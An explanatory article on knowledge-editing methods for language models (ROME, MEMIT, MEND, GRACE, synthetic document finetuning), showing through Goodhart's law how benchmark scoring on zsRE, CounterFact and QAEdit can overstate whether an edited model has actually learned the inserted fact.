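# Goodhart's law in knowledge-editing benchmarks: when a model learns the test rather than the fact

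## How a fact is edited into a language model and how success is scored

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing a trained language model so that it holds a specified new fact, without changing its other knowledge. A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and editing is meant to avoid the expense of retraining a large model to update one fact, such as who holds an office. Researchers compare the many proposed editing methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of facts to insert, each with questions to ask the model after the edit.

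*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one edit from such a benchmark as its running example. Given the words "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", the unedited model correctly continues with "French", since Darrieux was a French film actress. The edit should make it continue with "English". A researcher gives the editing method the sentence, the name and the new answer, and the method alters the model. The researcher then tests the altered model with three kinds of question. The first repeats the original sentence, which the model should complete with "English". The second rewords it, as in "Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of", and should get the same answer. The third asks about a fact the edit should not have changed, such as the mother tongue of Jean-Paul Sartre, which should still be "French". The score for each kind of question is the percentage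 of expected answers over thousands of facts.

A model can score high on all three percentages without taking Darrieux for a native speaker of English. It may only have learned to produce the word "English" when it sees the name "Darrieux". Such a model would pass on the original sentence and the rewording because both contain the name, and on the question about Sartre because that one doesn't. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure of what people chose it to track once they optimise it. Editing methods directly optimise the answer to the original sentence, and researchers choose between methods by all three percentages, so it is an open question how much of a high score comes from learning the fact and how much from learning the test.

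### The fact as a triple

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). An edit replaces the old object $o^c$ with a new one, $o^*$, called the edit target. The edit prompt is a sentence or question that expresses $s$ and $r$ but leaves out the object.

A triple captures only a small part of what a person would learn from the same news, and it runs in one direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same fact stated with Seattle first need separate edits.

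### How the methods work

Fine-tuning is ordinary training on the new fact. The researcher adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the edit target after the edit prompt, by minimising $-\log P(o^* \mid \text{prompt})$. This also changes the model's answers about other subjects. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one false fact at a time. After the edit, the new answer was always more probable than the old one on the edit prompt. But on questions about similar subjects, the right answer was more probable than the edit target only 40% of the time, down from 78% before the edit. A constrained version, which keeps every weight within a small distance of its old value, kept that figure at 70%, but it made the new answer more probable than the old one on only 49% of rewordings of the edit prompt.

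Another approach is to train a hypernetwork, a small network that outputs weight changes for a larger one, to produce good edits. The best-known example is MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). It starts from the gradient, the list of weight changes that a step of fine-tuning would make, and turns it into a more targeted update. For one training example, a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$, so the hypernetwork can work on the vectors instead of a huge matrix. The hypernetwork must first be trained on example edits. According to *PropMEND* (2025), which extends the method, each example contains the new fact, another input that the edit should affect, and an unrelated input. The training therefore closely resembles the benchmark. When Meng and colleagues trained MEND on the same kind of data as the benchmark, it scored 97% on rewordings of the new fact,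 but for similar subjects the right answer was more probable than the newly inserted one only 5.5% of the time. Training with unrelated inputs had evidently not taught it to leave similar subjects unchanged.

Locate-then-edit methods first search for where the model stores the fact. For ROME, the first well-known one, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 true statements. They added random noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the expected states just before the output, the decisive ones were in the middle layers at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name. ROME treats a weight matrix there as a lookup table. It computes a key, the vector that the layer produces at "Darrieux", averaged over several random contexts. It then searches for a value,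 the vector that makes the model output "English" when it replaces the layer's output. Finally, it changes the matrix slightly so that it maps the key to the value. The whole edit takes about two seconds.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT can handle large batches because it minimizes the squared error, whereas ROME requires the key to map exactly onto the value. Another successor, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), adds a projection that removes the parts of the update that would change the layer's output on keys from 100,000 Wikipedia triples.

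External-memory methods leave the model's original weights unchanged. GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), attaches a list of entries to one layer. Each entry has a key (the internal state that an edit prompt produced), a value that steers the model to the edit target, and a radius. If a later input produces a state within that radius of the key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the model runs as before. A new edit far from every entry gets a new entry. An edit near an entry with the same answer widens that entry's radius, and an edit near one with a different answer forces a split. A rewording triggers the edit only if its state falls within the radius, and often it doesn't. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that, under the usual scoring, GRACE on the open model Llama-3-8B got 100% on edit prompts and 0.8% on rewordings. They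 also classify WISE as an external-memory method, because it keeps new knowledge in a separate memory module.

Synthetic document finetuning most closely resembles the way a model originally learns facts. A language model writes many documents as if the new fact were true. For Darrieux, these might be biographies, interviews and film reviews in which she grew up speaking English. The researcher then trains the target model on them as on any other text. The fact appears in many settings, alongside some of its consequences, rather than in a single edit prompt. This method needs much more text and computation per fact than ROME does.

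### The two standard datasets

Most published scores come from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact.

zsRE stands for zero-shot relation extraction, the task its makers built it for in 2017. Other researchers later adapted it to editing. Its facts are true and are written as questions. One record printed by Meng and colleagues has the edit prompt "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the target "1958". The rewording is "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" It is clumsy because, according to Fang and colleagues, the rewordings come from back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back. The locality question in the same record is "When did the wave hill walk off end", which is unrelated to the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank. zsRE's locality questions are random in this way. Meng and colleagues considered them a poor way to detect damage,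 because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects.

CounterFact was designed to fix this weakness and another one. When an edit's target is true, the model may already assign it a fairly high probability, so a good score after the edit can overstate how well the method works. CounterFact's 21,919 records therefore use false targets. Each record starts from a true triple in ParaRel, an existing collection with several hand-written sentence templates for every relation. The false target is another object of the same relation, such as a different city or a different language. One template supplies the edit prompt and two others supply the rewordings.

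For locality, Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata for other subjects that share the relation and the *true* object, and took ten prompts about them. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. A rewording of its prompt is "Gazi University is headquartered in", and its locality prompts concern other bodies based in Ankara, including the Turkish Red Crescent and a football club. This is a much harder test of spillage than a question about the Wave Hill walk-off. But every locality prompt is about another subject, so none of them tests whether the edit changed the rest of the model's knowledge about Gazi University.

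A record also includes prompts for free text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". Researchers measure how repetitive the model's continuations are and compare their vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. Papers rarely feature these two measures among their main results.

### The three metrics and the two ways to score them

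Efficacy, or reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the edit target in response to the edit prompt. Generalisation is the same share when the prompt is reworded. Locality, or specificity, is the degree to which answers that the edit should not affect stay unchanged. Datasets differ in what counts as giving an answer.

CounterFact uses a probability rule. Write $P'$ for the edited model's probabilities, $p_i$ for the edit prompt of record $i$, $q_i$ for a rewording and $n_i$ for a prompt about a neighbouring subject. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over records. Then:

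$$\text{efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(o^*_i \mid p_i) > P'(o^c_i \mid p_i)\big]$$

$$\text{generalisation} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(o^*_i \mid q_i) > P'(o^c_i \mid q_i)\big]$$

$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(o^c_i \mid n_i) > P'(o^*_i \mid n_i)\big]$$

In zsRE the target must instead be the model's top answer:

$$\text{efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[o^*_i = \arg\max_o P'(o \mid p_i)\big]$$

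The generalisation score replaces $p_i$ with $q_i$, and the locality score replaces the edit with an unrelated question and its own answer. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reports that, in practice, evaluators score zsRE answers token by token, so an answer with three of four tokens right earns 0.75. They commonly use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens. Strict exact match gives no partial credit.

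Fang and colleagues define locality on zsRE as the share of predictions that stay unchanged after an edit. An unedited model should therefore score 100%, but their unedited Llama-3 scores 32%, so the figure must be accuracy against the correct answer. A zsRE locality of 25% may therefore mean that the model knew few of the answers to begin with, rather than that editing damaged it.

The gap between the probability rule and exact match is easiest to see with numbers. These are invented, for the words that might follow "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is":

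| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| English | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Italian | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| All other words, none above 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

After the edit, the model gives "English" a probability of 0.08 and "French" 0.05, so the edit succeeds under the probability rule. But the model would answer "Italian", so the edit fails under exact match. A one-word answer can't pass exact match and fail the probability rule, because a word that is more likely than every other word is also more likely than the old answer. The probability rule is also lenient about locality. If the probability of "French" for Sartre fell from 0.62 to 0.09 and that of "English" rose to 0.08, the rule would register no harm.

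The probability rule avoids a problem with requiring an exact match on the next word. "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" can continue with "the city of Glasgow", and a strict match would fail that correct answer. But because the probability rule compares only two named answers, it ignores everything else the model might say, and cases like the invented one above do occur.

How often the two scoring rules disagree varies widely. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and scored the same edits by probability and by exact match. For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact facts, efficacy was 99.6% by probability and 98.2% by exact match. For AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 96.4% and 86.0%. With the same method and model on Wiki-CounterFact, a different set of false facts, it was 86.7% by probability and 42.0% by exact match.

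The choice of scoring rule can also change how the methods rank. Pohl and colleagues compared four editors on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first under the probability rule, with a score of 0.866, and last under token matching, with 0.312. These scores appear to pool all of a record's test prompts, so failed edits may not explain the whole drop.

### The scores that made the field's name

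Meng and colleagues published the early results for ROME and MEMIT in 2022. The results are percentages, and the last column includes the unedited model's locality in brackets.

| Method and model | Edits in the model | Dataset | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | CounterFact | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 (78.1) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 | CounterFact | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 (83.0) |
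| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | CounterFact | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | CounterFact | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 (83.5) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | zsRE | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 (27.0) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | zsRE | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 (27.0) |

For single edits, lenient scoring can't explain the efficacy figures. Meng and colleagues found that after ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability on the edit prompt was on average 98 percentage points higher than the old one's, so the model did give the new answer. On rewordings of the prompt, the average lead was 63 points, which is still large but leaves much more room for cases in which the new answer beat the old one without being the model's top answer.

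After 10,000 edits with ROME, all three CounterFact scores are about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. On zsRE, where the model has to produce the answer, locality after the same number of edits was 0.9%. A ruined model can therefore score about 50% under the probability rule, so the effective bottom of that scale is nearer 50 than 0.

High efficacy has since become normal. Yang and colleagues tested six methods on up to three open models with the usual token-by-token scoring, and efficacy averaged 95.6% on zsRE and 96.5% on CounterFact. Generalisation on CounterFact averaged 40.5%. A repaired version of ROME scored between 42% and 47% on that measure, far below the 96.4% in the table above. The models and the scoring both differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the drop is about what one would expect when the target has to be the model's top answer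 rather than just more likely than the old one.

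## Why optimising an editing score need not install the fact

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to use it for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more it is expected of them.

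Goodhart's version is more useful here because it specifies what breaks down, which is a regularity. A language model that learned a fact from its training data will usually complete a sentence about it correctly and get it right in other settings too. This regularity makes sentence completion a reasonable test of an unedited model. An editing method changes the completion directly, so the edited model may or may not get the fact right in other settings.

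### Two sources of pressure

Part of the pressure on editing scores comes from the optimiser that runs inside each edit. When ROME searches for the value vector $v$ that will stand for the new fact, it minimises this loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_v(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_v(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$P_v$ is the model's probability when $v$ replaces the chosen layer's output at the end of the subject's name, $p$ is the edit prompt, and $x_j$ is a short random text placed before it. The first term is small when the model gives the edit target a high probability after the edit prompt, which is almost exactly what the efficacy test checks. Meng and colleagues stop the search once the loss falls to 0.05, or after 20 steps. Neither term can be negative, so a loss of 0.05 means the edit target has a probability of at least about 95%. If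 the matrix update then reproduces $v$ faithfully, the edit passes the efficacy test under either scoring rule. An efficacy of 99% therefore shows little more than that the optimiser worked.

The loss has two safeguards. The random prefixes prevent the search from settling on a vector that works only when the edit prompt opens the text. The second term is a divergence penalty that compares the model's predictions before and after the change for the prompt $p'$, here "Danielle Darrieux is a", and grows if the edit shifts the prediction away from "actress". But this is the only prompt about Darrieux in the loss for which "English" would be the wrong answer.

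The rest of the pressure comes from researchers, who compare methods and settings by their benchmark scores and keep what scores well. Meng and colleagues tried ROME with several sets of prefixes and compared them by the harmonic mean of the three CounterFact scores. The mean was 86.1 without prefixes and 89.2 with twenty short ones. Using longer prefixes (89.3) or three times as many (89.2) made little further difference. This is ordinary good practice, and a single comparison does little harm. It is more worrying when a whole field makes such comparisons on the same records, especially if some researchers design methods around a dataset's known structure.

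These pressures affect different scores. ROME's optimiser doesn't use the rewordings or the neighbouring subjects, so a high generalisation score from ROME is better evidence that the fact was installed than a high efficacy score, at least until researchers start choosing methods by it. Hypernetworks such as MEND don't have this safeguard, because they are trained on records like those in the benchmark. When Meng and colleagues trained another hypernetwork, KE, on CounterFact data, it failed much as MEND had. It scored 95.8% on rewordings but 6.9% on neighbouring subjects, and its free text became so repetitive that the fluency measure fell from 627 to 383.

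### Four ways for a score to part from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. They write $M$ for the measure and $G$ for the goal.

The simplest variant is regressional Goodhart, where the measure is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$. The option with the highest $M$ tends to have both a high $G$ and lucky noise, so its $G$ is lower than its $M$ suggests. Meng and colleagues, for instance, chose the layer for their fine-tuning baselines using a sample of 50 CounterFact records. On 50 records, a setting with a true success rate of 90% can easily score from 82% to 98%, so the best-scoring of a dozen settings is probably a good one that also got lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can allow for the expected luck.

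The damage done by the noise depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy between measure and goal is normally distributed. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that it is occasionally enormous, then among the highest-scoring options a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to editing scores, because they can't exceed 100%. Still, a method that achieved a perfect score by associating names with answers would have a very large discrepancy, and selection by score would favour it.

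Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. ROME may well do this. Meng and colleagues used 1,000 true statements for tracing, all of which GPT-2 XL completed correctly, yet the right word had an average probability of only 27%. Their search for $v$ aims at 95%. Among ordinary facts, a higher probability may go with better knowledge, but that pattern comes from probabilities far below the ones that editing produces, so we can't assume it extends that far.

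In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between the goal and the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades, which raises scores without anyone learning anything. Fine-tuning a model on the edit prompt until it gives the edit target comes close to this. ROME better fits another of their cases, in which the goal affects an intermediate variable, that variable affects the measure, and someone sets the variable directly. The tracing experiments behind ROME showed that the state at the end of the subject's name lies on the path to the answer. If the model stores the fact in that state, setting the state installs the fact. If the state only carries the fact towards the answer, setting it changes the answer but leaves the rest of the knowledge unchanged.

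Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with aims of its own. An optimiser inside an edit has none, so this variant can apply only to people. Someone who needs a model to know a new fact chooses a method by its CounterFact score, and researchers who know this have a reason to raise the score by whatever works, even without cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In editing, the equivalent of the bounty is a publishable benchmark table.

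### What the ROME update does to the matrix

The algebra of ROME makes the causal worry more concrete. Put the layer's existing keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values in the columns of $V$. Meng and colleagues assume that the old weight matrix $W$ is already the best least-squares fit between them, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. They want a new matrix $\hat W$ that minimises $\|\hat W K - V\|^2$ while mapping the new key exactly onto the new value, $\hat W k = v$. A vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ enforces that condition, and setting the derivative to zero gives

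$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k^\top .$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric and, by assumption, invertible,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

The expression for $\Lambda$ comes from substituting $\hat W$ into $\hat W k = v$. Nobody has a list of all the keys a layer uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 internal states the model produced while processing Wikipedia articles.

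A case with two dimensions shows the effect. Let $C$ and $W$ both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key maps to itself. Let $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Then $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$ and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, as intended. A key at right angles to it, $(0, 1)$, still maps to itself. But the nearby key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which used to map to itself, now goes to $(0, 1.4)$. In general, another key $k'$ receives a share of the change $v - Wk$ equal to

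$$\frac{k'^\top C^{-1} k}{k^\top C^{-1} k},$$

which is 0.8 in this case. A realistic $C$ can reduce the spillage. If the two components of ordinary keys tend to rise together, so that $C$ has 0.5 in its off-diagonal places, the share falls to 0.5 and the nearby key goes to $(0.3, 1.1)$.

Whether the spillage is good or bad depends on what the nearby key represents. If it is the key for "Darrieux" in a sentence with a different beginning, the spillage is generalisation, which the researcher wants. If it is the key for another French actress, the spillage is a failure of locality. The update does not distinguish between these cases, because the spillage depends on the angles between keys, which were set by the original training.

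The update formula also has no separate term for the relation. In GPT-style models, the internal state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" therefore produce identical states at "Darrieux", identical keys, and identical values from the edited matrix. Any difference between the two sentences has to arise at the later tokens and in the layers above the edit, where attention carries information from the name to the end of the sentence. Different prompts that open with the name also share a key, so the value that leads to "English" is present in both "Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of" and "Danielle Darrieux was born in".

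This alone doesn't count against ROME, because an unedited model's state at "Darrieux" can't reflect a later "not" either, and the model has to handle the negation at later positions. If $v$ resembles the vectors that ordinary facts produce at that point, the later layers can combine it with a "not" or a different relation in the usual way. But the loss is just as low if $v$ merely pushes the output towards "English" whatever comes next.

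### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Liu and colleagues argue that the optimiser will probably find the wrong sort of vector. They reason from adversarial attacks, in which someone adds faint, meaningless noise to a photograph of a panda and an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Neural networks contain shortcuts, meaning changes without semantic content that still produce a chosen output.
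2. An edit has the same objective as an attack, which is to move the output to a target with a small change. The attack changes the input and the edit changes the weights.
3. The editing objective covers when to output the target, but not when to withhold it.
4. Nothing else about the method ensures that the change works through the meaning of the sentence.

They conclude that edits are likely to run on shortcuts, and that precise editing and full semantics are conflicting goals.

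There is little doubt that image classifiers learn shortcuts. Meng and colleagues give an example of a similar failure in weight editing, where an edit raised the probability of the target while installing almost none of the fact. To make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they changed the attention weights in a late layer instead of the middle-layer matrix. The edited model completed the edit prompt with "Rome", which passes the efficacy test, but when prompted with "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it described a symbol of France.

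The claim that edits and attacks share an objective is only partly right. The search for $v$ resembles an attack because it uses gradient descent on a vector to force a chosen output. But ROME keeps its change small in the sense that it disturbs the layer's other associations as little as possible, and it hardly limits the size of $v$. An attacker keeps the noise faint so that the picture still shows a panda, which guarantees that "gibbon" is a mistake. In editing, "English" is the intended answer, and reaching it through a small change doesn't make it wrong.

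The objective contains very little about when not to give the target. ROME has a divergence penalty, and most methods include a term that preserves the model's behaviour on unrelated text, but neither covers a negated sentence about Darrieux. This applies to locate-then-edit methods, though, and Liu and colleagues limit their criticism to those. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on a fact in many settings, including some where the right next word is not the target.

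The argument is weakest where it infers a shortcut from the lack of a guarantee. Liu and colleagues ask whether anything can guarantee that an edit works through real semantics, and answer, "Currently, we think the answer is No." That seems correct, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it either. Ordinary training only rewards predicting the next word, yet it produces models that can use many facts flexibly, presumably because a shortcut that works in one sentence fails in thousands of others. The danger in editing comes from the narrow data, since one sentence and some random prefixes rule out very few shortcuts. The analogy therefore shows that shortcuts are possible and that the loss doesn't discourage them, but not that they must occur or how often they do.

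Some evidence suggests that an edit can install the fact. After ROME made the same Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-2 XL placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. After an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. Fifteen volunteers judged text from models with 50 different edits, and were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning. Meaningless noise wouldn't produce these results. But a vector that simply made Scottish words more likely after "Liberty Island" might produce the Loch Lomond example, so such examples don't show whether the model represents the island as *being in* Scotland or merely associates it with Scotland.

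*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides more direct evidence from inside edited models. It reports that a single sparse mask reverses more than 70% of edits not used to make it, although the edits concern quite different facts. Applying the mask during editing cuts the success rate from 98% to 38%. The paper concludes that locate-then-edit methods suppress retrieval of the old fact but leave the fact itself in place. Unrelated edits would be expected to share a mechanism if the optimiser kept finding the same shortcut, but sharing one doesn't prove that it is a shortcut, since ordinary facts presumably share retrieval machinery too. And because 38% of edits still succeed with the mask applied, the optimiser must also have other ways to make edits succeed.

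The evidence therefore has to come mostly from experiments. In Liu and colleagues' best-known experiment, edited models often still answer "English" after "is not". They also caution that an edit which passes their tests may still lack any real grounding in meaning. None of this shows that precision and full semantics conflict. A researcher could add negated prompts to the loss and look for a vector that handles both the original and the negated sentence, as the vectors of ordinary facts sometimes do. But negation would then be another target, so a good score on it would be weaker evidence that the model had learned the fact.

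### What would count as learning the fact

All this assumes that people know what a model should do once it has learned a fact. That is easy enough to decide for rewordings of the fact but often hard for its consequences, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory, an agent whose beliefs conflict with new information gives up the ones that explain and inform least, but philosophers have never agreed on how to identify them.

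Suppose an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian or some other nationality, and the edit gives no reason to prefer any of these, so it is unclear what probability the model should then give to "American" as Obama's nationality. Hase and colleagues think this problem is common, because even denying a simple fact leaves many possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places. More drastic edits make the problem worse. If the moon were made of cheese, it would be unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock.

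The edits in CounterFact have a milder form of the same difficulty. If Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, perhaps she grew up in England or had English parents in France. If Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow, it may have moved there from Ankara or always have been Scottish. The edit prompt gives no source, date or explanation, any of which would help a person choose between these possibilities.

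Even when a fact only makes another claim more or less likely, someone has to decide how likely that claim should be. Hase and colleagues imagine that biologists discover a species and a model learns that it is a vertebrate. This should change the model's estimate of whether the animal is venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts might disagree. The right answer also depends on what the model already believed, because two agents with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before calling its conclusions wrong.

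This weakens some tests much more than others. After an edit that makes English Darrieux's mother tongue, a model should accept the statement that it is English and shouldn't continue "Her mother tongue is not" with "English". Those answers are correct in every possible world where the edit is true. If another edit moves Gazi University's headquarters to Glasgow, asking which country they are in is nearly as safe, because the answer needs only the further assumption that Glasgow is still in the United Kingdom. But a question about whether the university teaches in Turkish has no correct answer after the edit, so a model can only guess which answer a benchmark will mark as right.

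True facts avoid much of the trouble because researchers can look up their consequences, as when a country elects a new president. Hase and colleagues suggest using events that happened after a model's training data ends, though they doubt that such edits are representative of corrections to older mistakes. CounterFact's targets are false, so researchers have no real-world record of their consequences to check.

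Hase and colleagues also question why a few gradient steps that make "Cowboy Carter" more likely after "Beyoncé's last studio album is" should rationally revise the model's knowledge about Beyoncé. Training on a fixed body of text never required the model to revise anything, so it may not have learned a revision procedure that an edit could trigger. They do mention a finding that, in fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which looks like the beginnings of such a procedure. Unlike the comparison with attacks, this argument doesn't assume that the edit exploits a shortcut. An edit could store the new answer in a meaningful form and still change nothing else, because the model has not learned to work out what follows from it.

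When an edited model fails to draw a conclusion, the editing method may be at fault, but the model may also be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or may never have had a single set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues therefore built a test in which the right answers are known. They generated sentences from Wikidata facts, with rules that make some properties likely given others. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture is probably an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on those sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, so that they could calculate exactly how far every related probability should move after any edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones. The test covers ten relations, whose dependencies Hase and colleagues wrote by hand, and it compares the model with an ideal reasoner, which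 is a much stricter standard than what most people mean by learning a fact.

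## Experiments that keep the edit and change the scoring

Scoring the same edited model differently can show what an editing score measures. Yang and colleagues did this for six editing methods, comparing the usual scoring with standard question-answering tests, in which the model generates the whole answer, including where it ends.

QAEdit was built from three existing datasets to test edits on facts that people ask about. It takes 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which people typed into Google, 11,313 from TriviaQA, which come from trivia websites, and 4,326 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions curated by OpenAI. One of the 19,249 records asks "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the target "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and reworded the question. The locality questions are drawn at random from zsRE, so QAEdit has the same weak check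 for damage as that dataset.

QAEdit's answers are true, so a model may know some of them before any edit. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each model only on the questions it had got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b using MEND (which doesn't run on Llama-3-8b), MEMIT, GRACE, WISE, a repaired ROME, and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that applies the loss only to the answer. They made each edit in a fresh copy of the model, so edits couldn't damage one another.

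The usual scoring gives the model the bare edit prompt, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output off at the length of the target, and gives credit for each matching token. The new scoring, WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding), puts "Please answer the question:" before the question. The model then generates each token from its own earlier output until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini judges the whole answer right or wrong.

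The table gives average efficacy in percent. The last two columns give the WILD average separately for the two external-memory methods and the four methods that change the model's weights.

| Dataset | Usual scoring | WILD | WILD, GRACE and WISE | WILD, other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 6.8 | 56.4 |
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 6.1 | 64.4 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 14.9 | 77.9 |

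The methods also averaged about 96% on QAEdit under the usual scoring, so the benchmark's difficulty explains little of the fall. But individual methods differ widely from the overall average. GRACE and WISE almost never pass, while ROME on Llama-3-8b still scores 69.1% on QAEdit and 87.7% on CounterFact. Scores on rewordings of the edit prompt also fell, though they started lower.

### What each change costs

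To find the cause of the fall, Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the scoring for Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit records. The table arranges their results so that each row keeps the changes above it and adds one more. The figures are again efficacy in percent.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
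| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of partial credit | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The last row uses full WILD scoring, as the main experiment does, yet ROME gets 55.6% here and 69.1% there. Sampling error on 3,000 records is only about one percentage point, so something else must differ between the two runs. It is therefore safer to compare results within this table than across the two tables.

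The instruction lowers most methods' scores by six or seven points. The drop is small, but it bears on learning, since a model that has learned who Grete Stern married should still answer correctly when the prompt includes a polite request to answer. Yang and colleagues note that such instructions usually improve the answers of the unedited Llama-3-8b.

When the model generates from its own words, adding the instruction cuts GRACE's match with the target from 99.6% to 3.6%. The extra words probably move the model's internal state outside the radius within which GRACE gives its stored answer. Yang and colleagues mainly blame the poor WILD scores of GRACE and WISE on errors that come after a correct answer. That explanation fits WISE, which drops from 48.2% to 10.8% once the model may choose where to stop, but not GRACE, which was already at 0.3% before that change.

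### Teacher forcing on a three-word answer

Let the target consist of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and let $q$ be the question. The usual score for one answer is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\Big[y_t=\arg\max_w P'(w\mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big].$$

The correct earlier tokens appear in the condition whatever the model would have written itself. Autoregressive decoding puts the model's own earlier tokens there.

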